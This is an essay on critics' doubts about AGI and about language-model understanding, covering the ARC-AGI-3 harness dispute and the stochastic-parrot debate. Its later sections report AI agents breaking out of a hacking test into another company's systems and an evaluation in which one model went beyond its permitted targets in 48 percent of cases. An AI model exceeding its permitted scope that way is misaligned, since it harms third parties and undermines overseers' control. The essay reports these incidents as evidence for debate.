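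## Doubts that artificial general intelligence is a coherent goal

Most fears about losing control of AI concern systems far more general than a welfare model or a face classifier. AI ethics critics refuse to plan around such general systems, arguing that artificial general intelligence has no agreed definition, that nobody can test it properly, that nobody should try to build it, and that it is impossible or at least very far off. Critics often don't separate these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

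Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that AGI is an undefined term and a bad goal for a research field. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue in a 2024 paper, presented on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that nobody can test AGI for safety and that the wish to build it is rooted in eugenics. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) can measure general ability. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that they have proved that building a human-like mind by machine learning is infeasible.

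Some of these claims are hard to reconcile. A proof that AGI is infeasible requires an exact definition of AGI, which many critics say does not exist. If no test can show that a system has general ability, critics also cannot use a test to show that a system lacks it. The claims that AGI is undefined and that it is undesirable are easier to reconcile, because a vague goal can still attract a great deal of money.

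### Rival definitions and six traps

OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of AI, defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that needed enormous amounts of training on each kind of work could meet OpenAI's definition but fail ARC Prize's, because it would learn less efficiently than a human. OpenAI also reportedly agreed with Microsoft on a threshold of $100 billion in profits, a third standard that doesn't specify how the system works.

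Blili-Hamelin and his fifteen co-authors, including Margaret Mitchell, describe six "traps" that they find across AI research and think talk of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal. Another is bad science, which vague goals encourage because nobody can refute a claim without exact content. Their example is a study that took a model's ability to connect objects with a wider visual scene as evidence of "imagination". A third trap is presuming value-neutrality, in which researchers treat the choice of which abilities count as intelligence as purely technical, although it is partly political. In a "goal lottery", the field adopts goals because of money or luck. "Generality debt" builds up when developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The last trap is normalized exclusion,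 in which the field routinely leaves out experts from other disciplines and the people who will have to live with the results.

The point about generality is probably the most useful for judging claims about AGI. Researchers may call a system general because it performs many tasks, accepts many kinds of data, or copes with tasks unlike those it was trained on. A system can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others. The paper is less convincing on how much harm the word "AGI" itself does. It gives many examples of poor research but does not compare work on AGI with other AI research, which also has plenty of badly defined goals.

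Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that some good goals, such as privacy and fairness, are contested, and they consider such disagreement healthy when it is out in the open. But they oppose making one contested idea, such as artificial general intelligence, the goal of an entire field, especially when pursuing it takes computing power that few organisations can afford. They want researchers to set many specific goals and to involve more people in choosing them.

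Defenders of AGI can reply with better definitions. In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed a scale of levels, modelled on the one used for self-driving cars, so that people could discuss how well and how broadly a system performs without agreeing on a single threshold for AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that this proposal avoids some of the traps, but they answer that people value AGI largely because it offers a single vision for the field, and that the words "general" and "intelligence" invite hype however carefully anyone defines them. If the field must have a common goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as hard to define as AGI, so they evidently object less to vagueness than to the fact that people can pursue AGI without asking whom it would help.

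### Testing something meant for everything

Gebru and Torres base their argument about safety on ordinary engineering practice:

1. Engineers show that a product is safe by testing it under standard operating conditions, the conditions in which people will normally use it.
2. They can do this only if they know what the product is for and where people will use it.
3. AGI is supposed to do any task in any environment, so it has no standard operating conditions.
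4. Nobody can therefore test AGI for safety in the usual way.
5. Researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead, and write safety protocols for those.

Many safety researchers would accept the point about testing, and some draw an equally severe conclusion. A proposal on the website Keep the Future Human would treat building highly general, capable and autonomous AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. Developers would be liable for any harm it did, even if they had not been careless.

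It is less clear that people should build only systems with defined tasks. Laptop makers do not test every program a customer might run, and a hospital could likewise test a general model for one job and forbid its staff to use it for others. Such restrictions work as long as the system stays within the job. They protect much less against a system that acts on its own and can take steps nobody assigned, which is the case that worries safety researchers most.

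Raji and her co-authors ask whether anyone could measure general ability. They compare AI benchmarks to the museum in a *Sesame Street* book, which claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The Muppet Grover walks through arbitrary rooms, including one for carrots, until he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. A benchmark for general ability likewise uses a fixed set of data and a way of scoring answers to measure something that has no fixed limits.

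Some critics question whether benchmarks for general ability have construct validity, meaning that they measure what people say they measure. These critics argue that such a test would need tasks chosen systematically, from a theory of general ability, and they found that two influential benchmarks were not built this way. The creators of GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and dropped some for practical reasons such as licensing. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, took 45 percent of its images from the United States and only about 1 percent from China. Companies still used such tests to make large claims. In January 2021, Microsoft called a high score on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI".

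Raji and colleagues don't think a bigger benchmark would help, because it would still be incomplete. They would use benchmarks only for well-defined tasks and study broader behaviour in other ways, such as audits and tests designed to make a system fail.

A small sample of performance can still be evidence of a wider ability. A driving examiner can watch a learner for less than an hour and make a reasonable guess about how they will drive elsewhere, because people have long experience of how driving tests relate to later driving. People have less experience with AI, and a system may fail where a person with the same score would not. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) applies this worry to AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. A professional exam may show that an agent is good at exams without showing that it could do the job.

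### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

Raji and colleagues set AGI itself aside and wrote little about tests based on games. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is therefore a harder case for their argument. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize designed the games around four abilities: exploring, modelling the environment, setting goals, and planning. It tested about 500 members of the public to measure how many actions people need, and says that humans can solve every game. This at least comes closer to the systematic design that Raji and colleagues found missing from GLUE.

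The best models at first scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 7.8 percent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

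The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long histories. The two headline scores came from different settings for how much reasoning the model does, but that explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 98.6 percent in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter.

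OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent. The objection is reasonable, since a test for people wouldn't make them forget their plan after each move, but OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores.

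ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the standard harness. It gives every company's model the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under them. OpenAI's preferred score measures a model together with the memory system its developer designed for it, which is closer to what customers use. Neither definition of AGI quoted earlier specifies whether the candidate for AGI is the model under minimal conditions or the model with its memory system.

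TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on Astra's higher score, 99.9 percent. Many news stories, including TNW's own, then compared that score with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two came from different harnesses. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model that had scored 30.2 percent, completed every level.

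ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". In the Provider Adapter, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it pointed out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world. Mike Knoop, a co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

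This episode supports the critics' argument about definitions. A nearly perfect score on a test with "AGI" in its name did not settle whether AGI had arrived, and the test's designers were among those who said so. François Chollet, another co-founder, has proposed that AGI will exist when people can no longer devise benchmarks that are easy for humans and impossible for AI, a standard that no single score could meet. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had already doubted whether ARC's tests justify the race for top scores that publicity for the tests encourages.

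A jump from 7.8 to 62.7 percent under the same conditions is strong evidence that Astra handles unfamiliar games much better than its predecessor. It is less clear how far the improvement extends beyond games. According to TNW, Astra at launch scored the same as the model it replaced on an index of many tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, which introduced a harder version the next day. Raji and colleagues' warning applies here in a modest form, since the game score is informative about one kind of task, but people need other evidence before generalizing to other kinds.

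### The argument from eugenics

Gebru and Torres also try to explain why so many companies pursue such a vague goal. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements expect technology to transform the human condition. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the case for grouping them, which is that they descend from the first wave of eugenics, have overlapping communities, and hold both utopian and apocalyptic beliefs about the future.

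Gebru and Torres argue that people in these movements helped make AGI a leading aim of the AI industry. They trace the values behind that aim to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, which sought to "improve" the population by controlling who had children. The main link is transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings with technology. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word, was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and class prejudice remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. As a result, they say, the industry produces systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and uses the language of safety to escape accountability.

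Gebru and Torres's history of the goal leaves out at least one other origin. Raji and colleagues, including Bender and Hanna, trace the ambition to build general-purpose AI partly to the General Problem Solver of the late 1950s, whose designers wanted both a program that could solve a range of problems and a theory of how problem solving works. This does not refute Gebru and Torres, who are explaining what drives the goal today rather than who first had it. But it does show that people can want a general machine for reasons unrelated to eugenics, and company executives may simply want the profits.

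Where an idea came from does not determine whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two founders of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, and researchers still rightly use the methods they developed, including to detect racial bias. How dangerous AGI would be depends on what it can do and who controls it, not on the history of the idea. If its builders did think some people's lives were worth less than others', that would be a reason to worry more about giving them very powerful AI.

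An idea's origin matters more when people believe it out of habit or on trust. Someone who has always assumed that intelligence is a single quantity by which people and machines can be ranked might reconsider after learning how eugenicists used that assumption. They would still need evidence about intelligence itself to decide whether the assumption was wrong. An idea's origin can also make people suspicious of its followers' motives. TIME reports that Gebru and Torres think these ideologies affect what their followers are willing to tolerate. Because that claim is about people alive now, their decisions would be much better evidence for it than the history of their ideas. Whether longtermism is a sound ethical view is a separate question.

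### A proof that AGI is infeasible

Van Rooij and colleagues make the boldest claim of all. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to create human-like AI by learning from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. The engineer can draw examples from a distribution D, and must use them to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that satisfies

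Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s, and n is the amount of information needed to describe a situation. The program must choose a human-like behaviour a little more often than random guessing would. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations become more complex, but not faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The engineer only has to succeed with a probability that is not negligible.

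Van Rooij and colleagues make the task easier in other ways. They assume that the data contain no errors, that the engineer can use any learning method that exists or ever will, and that a suitable program exists. They also grant that human thought is a form of computation, which many opponents of AGI would dispute. They reason that if the task is still infeasible under these conditions, it must be at least as hard in real life.

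Their proof works by contradiction and uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. The puzzle supplies samples of questions and answers, with a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable, meaning roughly that the time needed to solve it grows out of control as the puzzle gets bigger.
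3. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.
4. Anyone could run that method on samples from the puzzle and check the resulting program on fresh samples. If it beat guessing, a perfect program must exist. If it failed after enough attempts, there almost certainly is none.
5. The method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So no such method exists.

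Strictly, the result shows that the problem is NP-hard. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems have no fast general solution, though nobody has proved it. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AGI is possible in principle but infeasible in practice, and that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that resembles a mind only superficially. Computable, a Dutch-language technology magazine, reports van Rooij making the stronger claim that AGI with human-level cognition is "impossible".

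Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the argument. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The method in step 3 only had to learn how people behave, but step 4 applies it to puzzles that may have nothing to do with people. It could fail on those puzzles and still succeed on human behaviour.

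The difference matters because human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for instance, whereas the output of a good encryption function looks random to anyone without the key. Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning, applied to the labels of the photographs in ImageNet instead of human behaviour, would prove that no program can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which programs have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. Learning succeeds in such cases because the structure of the data suits the method, and a proof about AGI would have to show that human behaviour has no such structure.

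This objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands, but it does not show that anyone can build AGI, and Guerzhoy makes no such claim. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. To repair the proof, someone would need an exact mathematical description of human-like behaviour, which brings back the problem of definition. Without a proof, the claim that AGI is far off has to rest on forecasts and trends in what AI systems can do.

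Even a valid proof would have limited consequences for AI risk, because it concerns whether a machine behaves like a person. Chess programs beat the best human players without playing like them. Van Rooij and colleagues write that anyone who finds their AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. That may be good advice for psychologists who use AI as a model of the mind, but an AI system that failed such tests could still break into a bank's computers.

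### Risk without the concept

Many safety researchers could stop using the term "AGI" and keep nearly all their concerns. Whether people might lose control of an AI system depends on what the system can do, such as make long plans, break into computers, deceive its operators or copy itself to other machines. Researchers can define and test each of these abilities without agreeing on a theory of general intelligence.

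Gebru and Torres say safety testing should measure a specific danger under specified conditions. OpenAI's launch material for Astra describes a test of this kind. After the company's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the targets it has permission to attack. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and Astra in none when tested without the safeguards used in the company's products.

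Their argument about scope still applies to inferences from the result. An agent that stays within its limits in one test may not do so in an environment the testers never thought of, and any one test can establish less as people give the agent a wider range of tasks. Safety researchers often make the same point when they warn against relying on tests.

Some notion of generality still matters in the most extreme scenarios. A system that could overcome determined resistance from governments would presumably have to be good at many things, so evidence about one ability, however alarming, would not show that it could do this. But it wouldn't need to match humans at everything or meet anyone's definition of AGI. An exact definition matters much more in a contract or a law, where a court has to decide whether a particular system qualifies. The liability proposal for "highly general, capable, and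 autonomous" AI would need thresholds for all three properties, and Astra's two scores suggest that developers and regulators would also argue about which version of the system to measure.

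## Whether language models understand what they say

The critics' best-known claim about systems already on sale is that a language model does not understand the text it produces. The claim rests on an argument that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, published in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The dispute began with a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate. Their paper grew out of this dispute and won an award at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

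### Form, meaning and the octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, start by separating form from meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which they write as

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to get across. M contains every pair (e, i) where someone can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e.

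Listeners usually need more than the words to do this. They recover the conventional meaning of a sentence, which stays the same wherever people use it, and combine it with what they know about the speaker and the situation. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", that person has to work out that the photographer wants a pose with one hand inside the coat. Bender and Koller think that a system with access only to text can learn neither conventional meanings nor intents. Their argument runs as follows:

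1. Meaning connects expressions to intents, and intents are about something outside language. This may be the physical world or an abstract one, such as a bank account.
2. A language model, as they define it, learns only by predicting strings of text, so its training data contain nothing but form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to work out what expressions are connected to.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text its developers give it.

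They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot visit the islands, but is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts replying in B's place.

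Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O has never connected the word "coconut" or "rope" with any object. But B often praised A's messages about similar-sounding things, so O answers "Cool idea, great job!" and A is satisfied. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O has no idea what she means, and the bear eats her before she can discover the deception.

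Bender and Koller give A's mistake with the catapult as much weight as O's failure with the bear. People who write English normally mean something by it, so A read meaning into O's reply.

Bender and Koller also give two simpler examples. In one, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never on what a program outputs, and is then asked to run a program. In the other, a model is trained on English text and a separate set of photographs, with nothing linking the two, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair, and chose them to show that the training data lack what the tests require.

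### Examining the premises

The definition of meaning captures something most people would want from understanding. Someone who could talk about coconuts for hours but not pick one out of a pile would be missing part of what the word means. But Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models*, argue that much of meaning lies in how concepts relate to one another. On that view, a model that has learned how "odd", "even" and "prime" are related has learned a good part of what they mean.

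Bender and Koller's own definition of meaning also leaves more room for a model to understand language than the octopus example suggests. It allows intents about abstract worlds, some of which consist largely of symbols. A request for a list of words in alphabetical order, for example, is about text, which a language model does have access to. The gap between form and what it is about is much narrower for spelling or algebra than for coconuts.

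The premise about training data described the models of 2020 far better than it describes the products of 2026. According to Kempt and Lavie's *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026), models now also learn from worked solutions written by people, human ratings of the models' answers, and automatic checks on whether a proof or program is correct.

Bender and Koller exempted some training of this kind from their argument. They accepted that a system might learn meaning from text paired with photographs, or from conversations labelled by whether they had succeeded, to the extent that the data represent people's intents. Ratings of a chatbot's answers look similar to such labels. A model that writes programs and learns whether they ran correctly gets the information that the Java example withheld. Colleagues had pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify the output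 a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller replied that a learner able to interpret these tests has access to more than form. This reply preserves their conclusion, but it excludes a large amount of ordinary text from their argument.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, adds that a model's training does not set the limits of a product built on that model. GeneGPT, which connected a language model to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The model inside GeneGPT still worked by predicting text. A critic could fairly answer that being able to look up a gene in a database is different from knowing what a gene is.

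Most of the disagreement is about whether form carries enough information to learn meaning from. Bender and Koller cite research finding that Dutch children who choose to watch German television do not pick up German, and that infants in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from brief contact with a speaker but not from television or radio. Evidence about children is a poor guide to machines that process far more text than any child hears. Television also shows pictures along with words, so if this evidence counted against learning from text alone, it would also count against learning from text and images, which Bender and Koller consider promising.

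They also argue that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That would be true of a system that only memorised, but a pocket calculator can add numbers nobody has typed before because it applies a general procedure. Researchers can investigate whether a language model can learn general procedures from text, but the distinction between form and meaning doesn't settle the question.

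People wrote the text about a world they share, and Bender and Koller acknowledge that its patterns reflect what the writers meant, though incompletely. Some systems learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller write that if these systems became as accurate as those that learn from human translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest it would instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding, and critics could make the same argument about success at any other task.

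Elsewhere in the paper, Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. This is a riskier claim, because it is about what such systems can do. The philosopher John Searle, by contrast, imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing the language, and granted that his answers could pass for a Chinese speaker's. Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2, a 2019 model, for help with the bear emergency, and its replies were no more useful than the octopus's.

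### The parrot

In 2021 Bender, Gebru and their co-authors gave the argument its famous name, the "stochastic parrot". They wrote that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about how likely those forms are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning".

"Stochastic" means involving chance or probability. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each possible next token a probability,

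p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

During training, developers adjust the model to minimize the average of −log p over a huge collection of text, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. To produce text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Unlike an ordinary parrot, which repeats phrases it has heard, this procedure can produce sentences that nobody has written, so a new sentence is not evidence against the "stochastic parrot" description.

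Chance matters less than the word suggests. A developer can make the program always choose the most probable token, which removes the randomness without changing what the model has learned. "Haphazardly" is the stronger claim, because it suggests that only the statistics of word sequences hold the text together.

Lin calls "stochastic parrots" a folk theory of language models, an informal explanation that comes from mistaking one real feature of a system for the whole. Lin also notes that the phrase began as shorthand for the 2021 paper's much broader critique.

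In May 2026 Bender wrote that the phrase "stochastic parrots" is a description, not an empirical hypothesis, and is aimed at people's conduct. She allowed that models trained on both images and text may meet her definition of understanding in a very thin way. According to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, she told IEEE Spectrum a month later that she had never meant the phrase as an insult or as a label for all AI, only for language models that generate text.

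The emphasis on conduct fits the 2020 paper, much of which criticises researchers and journalists for writing that models "understand" or "comprehend". The concession about images has larger consequences, because many leading chatbots now accept pictures as well as text. If these chatbots have even a very thin understanding, people have to ask how much they understand, and of what, rather than only whether they understand.

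### Experiments with invented languages

Many people use the phrase "stochastic parrot" as a hypothesis, which Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) set out to test in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They argue against a "strong" version, which holds that relatively superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, can explain everything a model does. They attribute this version to popular usage rather than to Bender.

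Understanding is hard to test because a sensible answer is usually also a statistically likely one. Zimmerman and colleagues therefore described fictional languages in which the correct answer would look very unlikely to anyone who knew only the patterns of ordinary text. They gave the models no examples to copy. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen, counting Qwen with its step-by-step "thinking" on and off as two models, and collected 50 outputs from each of the five for every rule.

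One group of tasks tested whether models merely echo unusual material in a prompt. The models wrote stories of about twenty sentences under three conditions. The baseline prompt asked for an ordinary story in English. The second prompt made the same request but included a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". The third described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the output that came from the list.

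| Model | Ordinary story | Rare pairs shown, ordinary story requested | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen, thinking off | 0.0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| OLMo | 0.0% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen, thinking on | 0.0% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% |

The low figure for Qwen with thinking on is misleading, because the model's output included its reasoning in ordinary English. Without that reasoning, the share was 62.9 percent. Seeing the rare pairs raised their use slightly, but in most models this echoing accounts for only a small part of the result.

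In another group of tasks, the models had to put an irrelevant extra verb beside every verb and mark the extra verb with "-qw". In a harder version, the extra verb also had to be unrelated in meaning to the original. This goes against a strong tendency in English for nearby verbs to have related meanings. Every model chose less closely related verbs when instructed to, although some often failed to mark them correctly.

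The hardest tasks required translation between two invented systems. One had about 15 constraints. For example, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future tense in the second, so copying the ending gave the wrong meaning. All five models did better than random strings on this task. A second translation task had about 17 constraints, and the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is an identical string, the median similarity to the correct answer was 0.65 for Qwen with thinking, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and zero for OLMo and Llama. Qwen with thinking occasionally produced the exact answer.

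The models could have seen similar puzzles in training. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They acknowledge that the search cannot rule out that the models had seen such puzzles.

Zimmerman and colleagues claim to have shown only that some abstraction based on meaning exists in these models, not human-like understanding or even reasoning. They looked only at outputs, so they cannot say how a model represents a rule, or whether a model that failed did not grasp the rule or grasped it but could not apply it. The prompts that showed the rare pairs also differed in other ways from those that asked for the new language. Because of a copying error, two of the three prompt versions in one story condition were identical. The paper is a preprint covering part of a larger project,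 and its sample of models is too small to show why some did better than others.

Even with these limits, the results are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the hypothesis. They are less of a problem for Bender and Koller, whose argument concerns models that learn only by predicting text. Llama comes closest to being such a model, because its developers had not trained it further to follow instructions, and it gave the weakest results. Any increase in its use of the rare pairs when it was told to write in the new language, compared with when it merely saw them, could easily have been due to chance. It did better than random strings on the easier translation task, which is some evidence that predicting text can teach a model to follow unfamiliar rules. None of the tasks required a model to connect a word with anything other than more symbols.

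### Inside the models

Researchers can also look inside a model. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They could read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that fit the new board. Othello is an easy case because the list of moves determines the position, while ordinary text leaves out a great deal about the world.

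Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked it to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Although the question did not mention Texas, internal activity representing it appeared before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced this activity with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had evidently combined a fact about Dallas with a fact about Texas, but they also found a direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". They worked with a simplified copy of the model, and their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

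Zimmerman and colleagues cite a different kind of experiment, in which Hewitt and colleagues (2025) gave models new words. They added an embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token) for each word and left the rest of the model unchanged. The models could then explain in ordinary language what the new words meant, including some that have no ready equivalent in English.

In 2020, Bender and Koller anticipated the appeal to internal representations and replied that these capture similarity of meaning, which is only a weak reflection of meaning itself. The Texas experiment goes beyond similarity, because replacing the model's pattern for Texas with its pattern for another state changed the answer to that state's capital. But their more basic objection still applies, because nothing in the experiment connects the model's pattern for Texas, or the patterns for Austin and Dallas linked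 to it, to a place.

### A definition, a mechanism and an ability

The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* describes a public debate about whether language models "really understand" or are "just mimicking training data". Bender argued that they do not understand. Whether a model understands and whether it only mimics its data are separate questions that need different evidence, since a model could do much more than mimic and still not understand in her sense.

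When "language models don't understand" is a definition, it means that a model trained only on text has no link from expressions to intents about the world. The invented languages and the Texas experiment don't affect this, but how a model was built does, as Bender's concession about images shows. This description can therefore become outdated, even if no test result can refute it.

As a claim about mechanism, it means that a model produces text by recombining word sequences according to superficial statistics. Experiments that examine the inside of models are strong evidence that this account is incomplete, though models also use shortcuts like the one from Dallas to Austin. The evidence does not show that models rely on something other than statistics. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that a model may learn abstractions because they help it predict text, in which case learning statistics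 and learning something about meaning can be the same process.

People also use the phrase to predict what models cannot do. Kempt and Lavie think it fitted earlier models but not the newer "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps, check them and continue from the results. They cite a mathematical result that the type of network behind most language models can solve a larger class of problems when it can write out steps than when it must answer at once. They agree with Bender that these models lack grounding in the world, and therefore expect them to make strange mistakes. But they argue that such a model can still reason, and that how well it reasons is separate from whether it reasons like a person. Their argument is philosophical and includes no new experiments, but it shows that someone can accept most of what Bender says about understanding and still expect a great deal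 from the models.

A description can support some conclusions about risk even if no test can refute it. It matters who wrote a letter when a forgery would look exactly the same. It likewise matters to someone reading medical advice whether anyone meant it and will take responsibility for it. Bender and Koller point out that people grew attached to ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, even when they knew it was a program. If people readily find intentions in fluent text, a company that presents its chatbot as a knowledgeable friend is likely to mislead them, however good its answers are. This conclusion also depends on evidence about how people behave, which researchers can collect.

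But if the parrot description is compatible with every level of performance, it gives no reason to expect poor performance. An octopus that sent A working instructions for making a spear would understand no more than before by Bender and Koller's definition, but A might have survived. A system could likewise have harmful abilities without understanding in this sense, so anyone who infers from the parrot description that a system cannot be dangerous needs separate evidence about what it can do.

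Kempt and Lavie worry that the parrot metaphor leads the public to underestimate language models, which could leave people more exposed to the risks and weaken demand for regulation. Lin also thinks that treating the models as mere parrots understates the risks from their unreliability, their misuse and the scale of their use. Lin cites national surveys in which the metaphors people use for AI affect how much they trust it. This makes the worry plausible, but it isn't direct evidence about the effect of the word "parrot".

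## Machine agency and human responsibility

Some people treat the claim that language models understand nothing as a reason not to worry about AI agents. Scholars rarely state this argument in full, but readers of the technology journalist Casey Newton came close in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into another company's systems. One of them, whom Newton quotes in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, called it a category error to see intent in what the agents did, since "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action". Written out, the reasoning is:

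1. A language model understands nothing and intends nothing.
2. Only a system that understands or intends something can pursue an objective in a way that harms people.
3. A language model therefore cannot pursue an objective harmfully.
4. It therefore poses no danger as an agent, and any danger comes from the people who build or use it.

People who argue this way usually leave out step 2. Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment doesn't establish it, because it concerns what a system can learn about meaning, not what the system can do.

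### A chess program, a worm and a language-model agent

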